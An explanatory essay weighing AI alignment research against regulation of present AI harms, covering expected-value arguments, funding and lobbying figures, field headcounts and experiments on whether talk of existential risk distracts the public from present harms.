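In his 2003 reply to Hibbard, Yudkowsky wrote of creating a mind with a full human understanding of morality: "There is a high and beautiful sorcery to it." He called the wish to give an AI corporate or military goals "small and mean". Hibbard described the same attitude less favorably. He expected people working toward superintelligence to resist regulation as interference with their research, and said he had already seen this on the SL4 list.

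Training and taste seem to influence what researchers value. Bo and colleagues found that technical researchers valued studies of human subjects less than their colleagues did, and collaborated less across disciplines. This finding concerns interviews and experiments, so it extends to lobbying only by analogy. AI safety's institutions may strengthen the tendency. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* identifies four ways the field develops and spreads its ideas: career advice and web forums, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. Most of these reward people for solving hard problems or writing about them.

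The preference for research appears even among people who have chosen to work on governance. A former advocate at the Center for AI Policy, a Washington group that has since closed, estimates in *An Activist View of AI Governance* that the field has three governance researchers for every advocate, and blames funders whose staff are mostly academic researchers. The head of the French think tank CeSIA similarly complains in *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* that there is "no h-index for minds changed" (the h-index measures how often other scholars cite a researcher). If both are right, people are drawn to research in general, and the special beauty of alignment explains only part of its appeal.

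An individual's preference for technical work can be a good reason to choose alignment over regulation. Someone who is excellent at mathematics but bad at persuading people will probably help more in a laboratory than in a senator's office. The same preference is a poor reason for a donor, who can hire people with other skills.

### What a few people can do alone

Yudkowsky (2008), in a chapter on AI for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, sorted strategies for reducing a risk by how many people have to cooperate:

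- A **unanimous** strategy fails if even one person or small group defects. Giving up a technology forever is usually of this kind.
- A **majoritarian** strategy needs most members of a large group, such as a legislature or an electorate, to act. Slowing down a dangerous technology is an example.
- A **local** strategy needs only enough talent, money and determination in one place to finish a particular task. Speeding up a useful technology is an example.

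Yudkowsky thought local strategies were usually the most plausible. Raising a hundred million dollars is hard, but it is far easier than changing the whole world's politics. A political movement takes decades, and history books make success look likelier than it is because they mostly describe the movements that succeeded.

Apart from convenience, Yudkowsky's reason was that an AI might well give a lone defector the power to cause a global catastrophe. A majoritarian strategy, which needs most people but not everyone to cooperate, works only if no defector has that power. If AI improves in sharp jumps, the first system to cross some threshold of intelligence may determine everything that happens afterwards. A law that 95% of developers obey is then little use if one of the others crosses the threshold first, but a friendly AI has to be built only once, provided that nobody builds an unfriendly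 one sooner. The technical work would be useful with or without a sharp jump. If none came, he wrote, people could switch to making most AIs friendly, perhaps with laws that penalised researchers whose AIs caused damage.

This is a serious argument, and it doesn't depend on anyone liking puzzles. But the plan to switch later conflicts with his own view of politics. If a movement takes decades to build, people who wait to see whether AI improves gradually will start too late.

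The alignment strategy also depends more on AI companies than it once did. An outside researcher can publish an alignment method, but only a developer can apply it to a frontier model. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety group Redwood Research, used to think that the problem needed fundamental insights. In a remark quoted in *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, he now describes a list of about 40 measures that would probably remove much of the danger. None of them seems very hard, but he has become much more pessimistic about how many companies have the time or appetite to carry out. To the extent that he is right, the remaining work is to make companies act, which a few people cannot do alone.

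### Opponents, legislators and voters

Regulation has well-funded opponents, while nobody runs a political campaign against alignment research. Leading the Future, a network of American political action committees backed by venture capitalists and AI executives, has reported raising more than $75 million, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* (2026). In Europe, industry took part in 84 of the 97 meetings that senior European Commission officials held on AI in 2023, while civil society groups had 12, according to figures CeSIA's head cites from Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors lobbying.

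A newcomer might reasonably expect to achieve little against such opponents. Their wealth makes winning less likely, but an extra advocate might still add a lot where there are few. CeSIA's head gives the example of Samuel Buteau, who, working alone in Canada for the campaign group ControlAI, assembled a cross-party group of members of parliament and prompted hearings on superintelligence. This is one success, chosen by someone who favours advocacy, and it produced hearings rather than a law.

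Clumsy advocacy can also do more harm than failed research, which mostly wastes effort. It can make an issue partisan, help to pass a bad law that is hard to repeal, or even speed up development of the technology it warns about. Transformer reports that Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), which brought the danger to a wide audience, was part of the motivation for founding OpenAI. That gave people who had watched it happen some reason not to publicize the danger further.

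In 2003, Yudkowsky distrusted Congress partly because he doubted its competence, and some of that distrust still looks justified. CeSIA's head has met officials in charge of a government's AI policy who did not know what a jailbreak is (a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safeguards). But that ignorance is also a reason to send more people to brief officials.

Distrust of voters has less support as a reason, at least if the worry is that they would reject safety rules. In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a poll of 1,007 likely American voters, majorities in both parties preferred mandatory safety standards to deregulation, and 86% wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. A poll can't show whether those voters would recognise a workable standard. Nor does this one resolve a separate objection from Anton Leicht, an AI policy commentator interviewed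 by Transformer, who fears that a popular movement would demand bad policies and squander experts' credibility.

### Where the money comes from

Much of the money for alignment comes from technology fortunes and AI companies. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, has been the field's largest foundation, and its main donors are Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic employ their own alignment teams. An AI company can use alignment research to improve its products, but regulation may cost it money. In a survey quoted by Transformer, Daniel Filan, a researcher at the AI evaluation group METR, made a comparison that worries many insiders. He said that if people very concerned about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies, one might suspect that something was going wrong.

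Funding can change which views are common in a field without changing anyone's mind, because people whose views appeal to donors and employers get salaries and the others find different work. A respondent to *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* (2026) said most AI safety fellowships act as internship programmes for the AI companies. CeSIA's head notes there is no comparable route into lobbying.

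But donors' financial interests are not the only possible explanation. Open Philanthropy has long funded AI policy as well as technical research, which a donor who only wanted to avoid regulation would be unlikely to do. *An Activist View of AI Governance* attributes the shortage of money for advocacy to grant-makers' academic background and their informal way of judging applications.

### The expected-value argument

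The argument that has probably persuaded most donors relies on expected value, which is calculated by multiplying the value of each possible result of an action by its probability and adding up the products. A tiny chance of preventing an enormous loss can therefore be worth more than a certain but modest benefit.

In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) estimate the expected benefit of spending to make superintelligence safer. They assume that an AI catastrophe at least as bad as human extinction has a 0.1% chance of happening this century, and that $1 billion of well-aimed spending would prevent 1% of such catastrophes. The spending would then lower the risk by one in 100,000. On their most cautious estimate, 100 trillion people are still to come, about 10 billion per century for a million years, so the spending would save a billion lives in expectation.

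For comparison, Greaves and MacAskill estimate that malaria nets save 0.025 lives per $100, or 250,000 lives per $1 billion. Even if $1 billion spent on enforcing rules against present AI harms did as much good as the nets, the alignment spending would do 4,000 times as much good. That assumption is generous to enforcement, because harms like biased hiring rarely kill anyone.

The answer depends heavily on the inputs. The table shows the expected number of lives that $1 billion of alignment work would save, for comparison with the 250,000 that the rules would save.

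| Chance of catastrophe | Share of that risk the money removes | Counting only the 8 billion people alive today | Counting 100 trillion future people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 1% | 4 million | 50 billion |
| 0.1% | 1% | 80,000 | 1 billion |
| 0.1% | 0.01% | 800 | 10 million |
| 0.1% | 0.00001% | 0.8 | 10,000 |

Assuming the money removes 1% of the risk, someone who cares only about living people should prefer the rules if the risk is 0.1% and alignment if it is 5%, the median answer in a survey of AI researchers that Greaves and MacAskill cite. Someone who counts future people equally should prefer alignment unless the work is almost certain to fail. Nobody knows the figures in the second column, and Greaves and MacAskill concede there is no hard quantitative evidence on the cost-effectiveness of AI safety work.

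Another view gives future people some weight, but less than the living. If a life counts for 1% less for each year before it begins, the 100 trillion future lives count for only about 10 billion. The money spent on alignment then saves the equivalent of 100,000 lives, and regulation does more good. Greaves and MacAskill accept that even a modest discount like this defeats their argument, but they point out that moral philosophers almost universally reject such discounting. Other philosophers hold that extinction does not wrong people who never come to exist. Greaves and MacAskill reply that a superintelligence, or a dictator who controlled one, might rule a huge population for a very long time, so alignment would affect how well those people live rather than whether they exist.

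*Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad, 2023) disputes the estimate of future lives, because humanity could survive this century and still go extinct in the next. If the risk is 20% in every century, humanity can expect to survive only about four more. That leaves 40 billion future lives instead of 100 trillion, and the $1 billion saves 400,000 of them, which is barely better than the rules. In Thorstad's own example, pandemic prevention, a 20% risk per century raises one estimate of the cost of saving a year of life from $18–$50 to $7,100–$20,000. Oddly, the more dangerous someone thinks later centuries will be, the less saving humanity in this one is worth.

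*Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* replies that the risk might fall almost to zero if humanity gets through the present danger. Even a 1% chance of that would add a trillion expected lives, and the money would save another 10 million. The comparison therefore depends on a guess about the very distant future. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, argue that a democratic government cannot use such reasoning because it would justify extreme sacrifices by people alive today. They think ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports preventing catastrophes.

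These calculations all compare preventing catastrophe with reducing present harm. They don't show that alignment is better than regulation, because laws might prevent catastrophes too. Greaves and MacAskill list policy work beside safety research. In *Where I Am Donating in 2024* (2024), a donor who ranks AI as the most important existential risk concludes that alignment research may well not succeed in time, and favours advocacy for laws to pause or slow AI development. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research has estimated that a strong international agreement would cut the risk of an AI takeover from about 45% to 19%. These numbers are guesses, and one more advocate would raise the chance of such an agreement only slightly. But anyone who supports alignment work because it has a small probability of a huge benefit has to accept the same argument for political work.

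By 2026 many leaders of the field had drawn that conclusion. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* surveyed 59 attendees of a summit on existential risk. They picked up to three of 14 areas that most needed significantly more resources, and most often chose advocacy, policy and governance, and corporate advocacy. Only 15% chose technical safety research, which came tenth. Commenters objected that the organisers had invited people with similar views, so the result may not hold for the whole field. Respondents could also think that alignment matters most but already has a larger share of resources, since the question was only about where extra resources should go.

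### Does it matter where a preference comes from?

Even if every alignment researcher had entered the field because they enjoyed the mathematics, their work could still be the best use of their time, just as a surgeon who craves status may still perform necessary operations. Rejecting a belief merely because of how someone came to hold it is the genetic fallacy.

The origin of a belief affects how much weight other people should give to the believer's opinion. If researchers would have considered alignment the most important problem regardless of the facts, their agreement is not evidence that it is. Other people then have to examine the arguments themselves, such as Yudkowsky's claim about sharp jumps or the numbers in an expected-value calculation.

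The same suspicion applies to people who prefer regulation. A lawyer may find legal remedies natural, and a scholar of discrimination has built a career on studying present harms. The head of CeSIA argues that the field should do more advocacy, but also advises readers to discount this argument because CeSIA itself does advocacy.

### Why present harms can be the easier cause

In some ways, regulating present harms has the greater appeal. Its beneficiaries include parents worried about chatbots, women whom strangers have humiliated with deepfakes, and graduates who can't find a first job. Unlike people not yet born, they can testify, sue and vote. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First told Transformer that organisers put the people most affected at the centre because they "are going to fight the hardest". By contrast, a protest against the AI race in San Francisco in March 2026 drew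 a couple of hundred people at most.

Catastrophic risk also received little attention in a United Nations consultation on AI. CeSIA's staff searched 1,534 written submissions and found that 518 mentioned "cyber", 15 mentioned "superintelligence" and one mentioned "takeover". Searching for exact words misses submissions that express the same concern differently, and a reader later found that about 7% raised something like loss of control. Even so, a person who wanted to work where few others did might sensibly have chosen to work on preventing an AI catastrophe.

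Some people in AI safety have long worried about a different diversion, according to Transformer. They thought that taking up popular concerns would push existential risk out of legislation, and Leicht still thinks so. McCoy and other organisers answer that existential risk will get into legislation only through a coalition with people angry about jobs, surveillance and children's safety.

The victims of a harm may not form a constituency, though. They can organise against it only if they know about it, and many of the job applicants screened by software in New York did not know about it.

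## What does alignment work cost in regulation forgone?

Alignment work takes away from regulation whatever work on rules the same people and money would have produced if the alignment field had never existed. The size of the field is a poor measure of this loss, because many alignment researchers would otherwise be making models more capable, working in finance or teaching mathematics. Mulgan (2026) makes the relevant comparison in *The AI distraction machine*. He accuses technology companies of promoting ethics centres and model safety as an alternative to legislation, and writes that the ethics bodies attract many bright people who might otherwise be working on enforceable rules. He doesn't estimate how many, and his complaint covers AI ethics as well as alignment.

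### A calculation with invented numbers

Suppose that 100 people do alignment research and that, if the field did not exist, 60 of them would build AI products, 30 would work in universities or finance, and 10 would draft, enforce or campaign for AI rules. Alignment research would then divert 10 person-years from regulation each year, not 100.

Concern about alignment also brings people into policy. Suppose that 15 people came to work on AI rules because they first worried about alignment, and that 3 of them would have done so anyway. Regulation gains the other 12, which leaves a net gain of two person-years a year after subtracting the regulatory work forgone.

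These numbers are invented, and small changes to them reverse the result. If 20 of the 100 researchers would otherwise have worked on regulation, regulation loses eight person-years of work annually instead of gaining two.

The calculation also assumes that nobody replaces a person who goes into alignment instead of regulation. If an agency has money for five inspectors and one good candidate goes into alignment, the agency hires the next candidate on its list and loses only the difference in ability between the two. A campaign group that can't find a suitable replacement loses all the work that person would have done.

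Which rules people work on also matters. The 12 newcomers might all write rules about catastrophic risk, while the 10 missing people would have regulated hiring software. Someone who cares mainly about present harms would then count a loss of 10 people and no gain.

### How many people do each kind of work?

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that the equivalent of 600 full-time staff work on technical AI safety and 500 on non-technical AI safety, which includes policy, governance and advocacy. The 500 work in 49 organisations, and their number has been growing by about 30% a year. These figures are probably too low, because they can miss people who spend only part of their time on safety, and earlier counts have needed upward revision. A 2022 estimate put the number of technical researchers in 2016 at fewer than 50, but the 2025 analysis puts it at more than 100.

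These figures can replace the imaginary field in the calculation, though the shares are still guesses. If 10% of the 600 technical staff would otherwise have worked on regulation, the loss is 60 person-years a year. That loss is offset if at least 60 of the 500 non-technical staff, or 12%, would not have worked on AI rules without the concern about alignment. The true share is likely higher, since these organisations exist largely because of that concern.

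But only about 125 of the 500 press for laws, if a former Washington advocate is right that there are three governance researchers for every advocate. Many also work on catastrophic risk, so they do little to replace an inspector of hiring software.

Some people have moved from supporting alignment work into AI policy. Luke Muehlhauser, who debated Hibbard in 2012 as head of the Singularity Institute, later became a grant-maker in AI governance at Coefficient Giving, the field's largest funder. Anthony Aguirre co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which funded technical safety research in its early years. He is now also a co-founder of the Pro-Human AI Coalition, a group of more than 50 organisations that coordinates work on state, federal and international AI policy. These examples don't show what either man would have done if he had never heard of alignment.

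Staff who work on present harms are much harder to count. Many work for unions, civil rights groups, consumer organisations and law schools, where AI is one subject among several. A lawyer who spends a third of the year on biased hiring software will not appear in any list of AI organisations.

### Where the philanthropic money goes

Coefficient Giving reports in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) that it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and the growth of the field in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. It expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, and it committed $352 million in August alone. Its largest AI safety grant so far is $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by the computer scientist Geoffrey Irving.

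*AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a digest for people who seek or give grants, lists eleven funders. The five expected to give the most in 2026 are below. Many of the figures are best guesses based on public information. The 2025 figure for Coefficient is somewhat higher than Coefficient's own figure.

| Funder | Given to AI safety in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion |
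| Longview Philanthropy, an adviser to wealthy donors | $60 million | $350 million |
| OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit with a large stake in OpenAI | $0 | $250 million |
| Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit | $30 million | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), financed by Jaan Tallinn | $35 million | $30 million |

The eleven funders together account for roughly $550 million in 2025 and $1.8 billion in 2026, with some money counted twice where one funder gives to another.

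These totals include more than alignment research. Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, lists liability laws, data-centre certification, labelling requirements and off-switches among his priorities, so SFF's money can support legal limits on AI companies. Coefficient ran a call for AI governance proposals that closed in January 2026, according to a copy of the call kept by Longterm Wiki. It also recently hired Caleb Watney to lead its AI policy work in Washington. The OpenAI Foundation's plans cover biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI's effects on young people as well as model safety.

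The biggest commitment on the other side is Humanity AI, a joint pledge of $500 million over five years. The ten foundations behind it include Ford, MacArthur, Mellon, Mozilla, Omidyar and Packard, according to the MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI*. In November 2023, ten American philanthropies pledged more than $200 million for work on AI's present harms but set no timetable.

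Spread evenly, the Humanity AI pledge comes to $100 million a year, about one-eighteenth of what the AI safety funders expect to give in 2026. Grantmaking has started slowly. Mellon Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* (2026) reports $8 million in first grants from the shared fund in May 2026, with another $10 million for an open call.

Not all of this money will pay for regulation either. The open call that Humanity AI (2026) announced in September covers education, labour, and the arts and humanities. It invites communities to shape how AI is governed and to build AI on their own terms. Some grants may therefore produce software or teaching materials without affecting any law.

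### Grants to AI ethics groups

If alignment work were taking money from people who work on present harms, their grants might have shrunk when talk of extinction from AI increased sharply in 2023. In *Attention on AI X-Risk Likely Hasn't Distracted from Current Harms from AI* (2023), Erich Grunewald looked for signs of this in the records of the Ford and MacArthur Foundations, two major funders of AI ethics. He worked in AI governance and described himself as closer to the people worried about existential risk.

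He followed three groups: the Algorithmic Justice League, which Joy Buolamwini founded; AI for the People; and the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which the computer scientist Timnit Gebru founded after leaving Google.

| Donor and recipient | Grants from 2019 to 2021 | Grants in 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ford to Algorithmic Justice League | $0.21 million (2019), $0.20 million (2020), $0.57 million over five years (2021) | $1.33 million over three years |
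| Ford to AI for the People | $0.30 million (2021) | None listed |
| Ford to DAIR | $1.00 million over three years (2021) | $1.10 million over two years |
| MacArthur to Algorithmic Justice League | None listed | $0.50 million over two years |
| MacArthur to AI for the People | $0.20 million over two years (2021) | $0.35 million over two years |
| MacArthur to DAIR | $1.00 million over two years (2021) | None listed |

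The total hardly changed between the 2021 grants ($3.07 million) and the 2023 grants ($3.28 million). But the Algorithmic Justice League's funding from Ford rose from about $110,000 a year under its 2021 grant to about $440,000 a year under the new one.

Ford made its 2023 grants in August, after the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction. Grunewald acknowledges that the MacArthur grants may have come before the surge of attention. He also points out that foundations can take many months to decide on a grant, and longer to change their priorities. The table makes an immediate collapse in funding implausible, but it doesn't rule out that the three groups would have received more if nobody had talked about extinction.

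DAIR has since received another $500,000, in the first round of Humanity AI grants in May 2026. Causeartist's *Humanity AI Awards $18M to Shape AI for the Public Good* (2026) lists five of the nine organisations that each got that amount. The five include DAIR and the AI Now Institute, whose leaders had criticised the extinction statement, but not the Algorithmic Justice League or AI for the People. Since Ford and MacArthur both back Humanity AI, its grant to DAIR might also replace money they would have given directly.

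These sums are small compared with the grants for alignment. Coefficient's $160 million for Resolution is almost 50 times the total of the 2023 column. That gap gives AI ethics groups good reason to feel poorly funded, but it isn't evidence that Resolution's money would otherwise have gone to them.

### What the industry spends on lobbying

*Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026), an analysis by Issue One, a group that campaigns for cleaner politics, adds up federal filings from 11 large technology companies and their leading trade associations. They spent $41.8 million on lobbying from January to June 2026, 10% more than in the same months of 2025. Six of the companies (Alphabet, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI) paid for 324 lobbyists in the second quarter, about two for every three members of Congress.

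Spending kept rising after that, at least among the AI specialists. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), by the news division of the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million in the third quarter, 61% more than a year before. POGO and Issue One must be counting differently, because POGO's growth rate implies that these companies spent about $6.1 million in the second quarter, while Issue One's figures add up to $4.4 million. Meta alone spent $5.9 million in the third quarter, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026).

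A wider count includes every company with an interest in AI, from hospitals to arms makers. In *Generative Influence*, a study for the consumer group Public Citizen, Tanglis and O'Grady (2026) searched five years of federal filings for mentions of AI, autonomous vehicles or data centres. They found 3,570 people who lobbied on these subjects at least once in 2025, up from 1,332 in 2022. The 2025 figure is 26% of all federal lobbyists and is clearly the source of the "around 3,500" that Mulgan mentions. It is also more than three times the estimated AI safety workforce, although most of these lobbyists work on other subjects too.

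One lobbyist can have several clients, so Tanglis and O'Grady also counted each pairing of a lobbyist with a client. Companies and their trade groups accounted for 5,016 pairings, or 82%. Unions, universities, advocacy organisations and other non-corporate clients accounted for the other 1,094. If each pairing represented the same amount of work, industry would have lobbied between four and five times as much as everyone else combined.

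Lobbying totals also include spending that doesn't oppose regulation, however. Anthropic spent nearly $2 million on lobbying in the second quarter of 2026, on issues including AI safety standards and export controls, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). Musicians and publishers pay lobbyists to defend copyright against AI companies. Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* puts payments to outside firms for AI-related lobbying at almost $130 million in 2025, including more than $1 million from the Recording Industry Association of America. That total is imprecise because filers don't have to say how much of a payment went to each issue, and it leaves out companies' own lobbying staff.

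Even if only a small share of philanthropic spending on alignment was diverted from regulation, the loss to regulation could be large. At the pace of early 2026, Issue One's 11 companies and trade groups would spend about $84 million on lobbying in a year. Coefficient alone expects to commit more than $1 billion to its AI safety portfolio. If a tenth of that, or more than $100 million, would otherwise have gone to advocates of regulation, they would have lost more than the companies and trade groups spend on lobbying in a year.

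This comparison has limits. American tax law penalises private foundations that earmark grants for lobbying, so a foundation can't simply fund a lobbyist for every one Meta hires. It can pay for research, public education and some lawsuits. The companies also have other means of influence, including election spending, which lobbying disclosures don't cover.

### Would alignment researchers have been good at regulation?

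Coefficient recently approved $10 million to help Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medalist, set up an institute that encourages top mathematicians to work on AI safety. Most of those mathematicians would otherwise be proving theorems, and few would have drafted a bill or argued a discrimination case, so the grant may hurt mathematics but probably doesn't hurt regulation much.

Other skills transfer better. Someone who can work out what happens inside a model, or find prompts that defeat its safeguards, could do that work for a government inspector. Irving was previously chief scientist at the British government's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models. His career shows that alignment organisations and public bodies can want the same people, although the institute is not a regulator and does alignment research itself.

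Diversion seems most likely among people starting their careers. A student who understands both computing and law may have no strong preference between alignment and policy, and will tend to choose whichever offers a fellowship, a supervisor and a salary. Donors could reduce this diversion by funding more policy fellowships, without closing any alignment projects.

Regulators would also need money to hire the extra people. If a government won't pay for enforcement, regulation gains very little when a good engineer decides not to do alignment research.

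### Would the funders have given to regulation at all?

Coefficient's other giving is the best clue to where its alignment money would otherwise go. It supports work on global health, farm animals and biosecurity, and it has set aside $175 million in 2026 for charities that GiveWell recommends, which mostly fight disease in poor countries. The alignment money might well go to malaria nets, or it might go to AI policy, which Coefficient already supports because it is worried about the same catastrophe. It seems less likely to go to work on rules for hiring software.

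Coefficient's AI spending has not obviously reduced its funding for other causes either, since it says it is also giving significantly more to global health and farm animals this year. It names staff time, rather than money, as the main limit on its work. If so, an alignment grant takes away from policy work partly by using hours that a grant-maker could have spent on a policy proposal. Faster decisions use less of that time, and Coefficient approved Tsimerman's grant 12 days after the first conversation.

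The funders of Humanity AI are just as unlikely to switch in the other direction. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundations Commit $500 Million to Curb AI Developers' Influence* describes them as supporters of the humanities, opponents of inequality and funders of fair technology. They came to AI through those missions. If alignment research ended, Ford's budget would probably not change, and Coefficient would probably not join Ford.

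Some company-linked money funds neither alignment work nor regulation. *Supporting Communities* (OpenAI Foundation, 2026) reports that the foundation gave $50 million to 163 community nonprofits in October 2026. The grants let them explore how AI can help with local services, arts and journalism, and each group can decide whether to use any AI tool.

Direct competition is more likely over donors who have not yet chosen what to fund. Coefficient says it is preparing for a possible wave of new philanthropic money, and wants organisations in its fields to be large enough to use it well. A newly rich donor who is worried about AI will find alignment groups with detailed plans for spending the next $50 million, while a civil rights group with two people working on AI can't offer anything similar. If alignment work does divert money on a large scale, this is a likely way for it to happen.

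### How should one count alignment staff at AI companies?

The alignment teams at the leading AI companies are small. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) roughly estimated that about 3.4% of these companies' staff focused on safety in March 2026, including some 200 people at OpenAI and two or three at xAI. The figure depends on which jobs count as safety work, such as alignment research, attacking models to find weaknesses, and removing abusive content.

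AI companies' spending on alignment takes no money from regulation. If OpenAI closed its alignment team, it would hire other engineers or keep the money.

Alignment researchers at AI companies have a close knowledge of frontier models that governments badly need. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5% of 200 such researchers would otherwise have worked for a public agency. That is only 10 people, but an agency with 40 technical staff would have grown by a quarter. The agency would have to persuade them to take a much lower salary, which is a reason to guess a small percentage.

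Some company researchers may still leave for independent work. Coefficient thinks many people at frontier companies could have more impact by starting their own projects, and it has launched Project Tailwind to find and fund founders of new AI safety initiatives. Researchers who make that move keep their knowledge and can more easily criticise their former employer or advise a legislature.

It makes sense to count company staff separately from independent researchers. Both may run the same test on the same model, but if the model fails, the company researcher may need the employer's permission to tell anyone.

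## Does talk of catastrophe make the public care less about present harms?

*The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* (Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, 2023), written by three Montreal academics and a Google vice president, explains how talk of catastrophe might make the public care less about present harms. Attention and resources are limited, so governments pass only so many laws in a year and researchers can't study every danger. People also take cues from one another about what deserves attention, which concentrates public discussion on a few subjects. If extinction becomes one of them, surveillance or biased software may no longer be among them.

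Richards and colleagues thought that giving priority to the risk of extinction from AI might hinder efforts to reduce known harms, but they expected work on known harms, such as manipulation by AI, to help prevent extinction too. They objected to making extinction risk a global priority, though they did not want research on it to stop. They compared it to the risk of an asteroid strike, a real danger on which governments spend little because other dangers are more pressing.

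Even if people's attention is limited, time spent on extinction need not come from time spent on present harms. Suppose someone spends an hour a day on the news, including two minutes on biased hiring software. Five minutes on extinction could displace those two minutes, but there is far more to displace in the 58 spent on football, elections and the weather. Reading about extinction might also get them interested in AI, and so in hiring software. Richards and colleagues conceded that talk of rogue AI draws attention to AI safety, though they feared that such an emotive subject might backfire. They didn't measure either effect.

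### Does worry run out?

Psychologists have a stronger version of this idea, called the finite pool of worry. It holds that people have limited emotional resources, so more worry about one threat leaves less for others. The rival hypothesis, affect generalisation, holds that worry about one threat spills over to others. Someone who learns that a company's product might kill people is unlikely to worry less about its privacy policy. *Cross-crisis effects of COVID-19 on air pollution risk perception and mental stress* sets out both hypotheses and describes the evidence as mixed.

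The COVID-19 pandemic let researchers test whether a sudden new worry reduces people's attention to an older one, or how much they worry about it. Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023), in *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*, found that as attention to COVID-19 rose, attention to climate change fell but worry about it did not. Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19*, surveyed 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and again in June 2020. They found little sign that concern about climate change had diminished, and respondents considered climate change a bigger threat than the virus.

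Attention therefore seems to run out more easily than worry. But lost attention may still matter. CU Boulder (2020) describes work by the researcher Mrkva, who found that directing people's attention to a threat a few times, for a few seconds each, made it seem more severe. Mrkva also found that Google searches on 12 other issues dropped sharply as coverage of the coronavirus grew, and pointed to a Gallup poll in which the share of Americans who called climate change the country's most important problem fell from 5% to 2%.

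Climate change and a virus are also less closely related than extinction and biased hiring caused by AI. Those two dangers come from the same technology, and sometimes the same companies, so worry about one might more easily lead to worry about the other.

### The Zurich experiments

The most direct test comes from Hoes and Gilardi (2025), two political scientists at the University of Zurich. Their paper, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, reports three online experiments from 2024, which recruited 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Nobody took part twice.

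Hoes and Gilardi randomly assigned participants to four groups. One group read five news headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a catastrophic risk. A second group read five about its present harms, and a third read five about its benefits. The control group read none. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that differences in writing style would not influence the answers.

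Participants then rated possible effects of AI in up to three ways:

- **Capability:** how likely AI is to cause the problem or be capable of causing it.
- **Likelihood:** how likely the outcome is within ten years.
- **Impact:** how significant the outcome would be if it happened.

Study 1 used the capability question. Hoes and Gilardi then realised that it might mix up likelihood and impact, so they asked about those two separately in Study 2 and about all three in Study 3.

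The table gives the effect of the catastrophe headlines. A positive number means that reading them raised the rating.

| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Effect | p-value | Adjusted p-value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 | below 0.01 |
| Capability to cause existential harm | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | below 0.01 | 0.01 |
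| Capability to cause existential harm | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| Capability to cause present harms | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 | below 0.01 |
| Capability to cause present harms | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| Capability to cause present harms | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.27 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of present harms | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.03 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood of present harms | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
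| Impact of present harms | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | below 0.01 | 0.051 |
| Impact of present harms | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.45 | 0.67 |

A p-value is the probability of a result at least this large if the headlines had no effect, and researchers usually look for one below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses before collecting their data. With that many tests, three or four would fall below 0.05 by chance alone, so the adjusted column is safer to rely on.

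Concern about present harms rose in six of the seven results. Only one result, a rise in Study 1, remains statistically significant after the adjustment. It fits the idea that worry about catastrophe spreads to present harms, but the rise on the same question in Study 3 was smaller and less certain, so the evidence for spreading is not strong either.

The only negative result is in Study 2, where readers' ratings of the impact of present harms fell by 0.42 points out of ten. After adjustment, the fall narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. Study 3, which had more participants, found a slight rise. Its figures imply a 95% confidence interval from roughly −0.2 to +0.4, so a fall as large as 0.42 is hard to believe for Americans. However, Study 3 included no Britons, and its participants rated every statement, whereas those in Study 2 rated one chosen at random from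 each category. The catastrophe headlines might still have had some effect on British readers.

In every group of Study 3, participants thought AI was both more able and more likely to cause present harms than existential ones. They rated the impact of the two about equally, which is strange if they took extinction literally and suggests that the impact scale is imprecise.

### Limits of the experiments

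Five headlines are little exposure compared with months of news coverage. The risk of extinction from AI had also been in the news for much of 2023, before the experiments. If that coverage had already made people care less about bias, it would have affected the control group too, and comparing the groups would not have revealed the effect.

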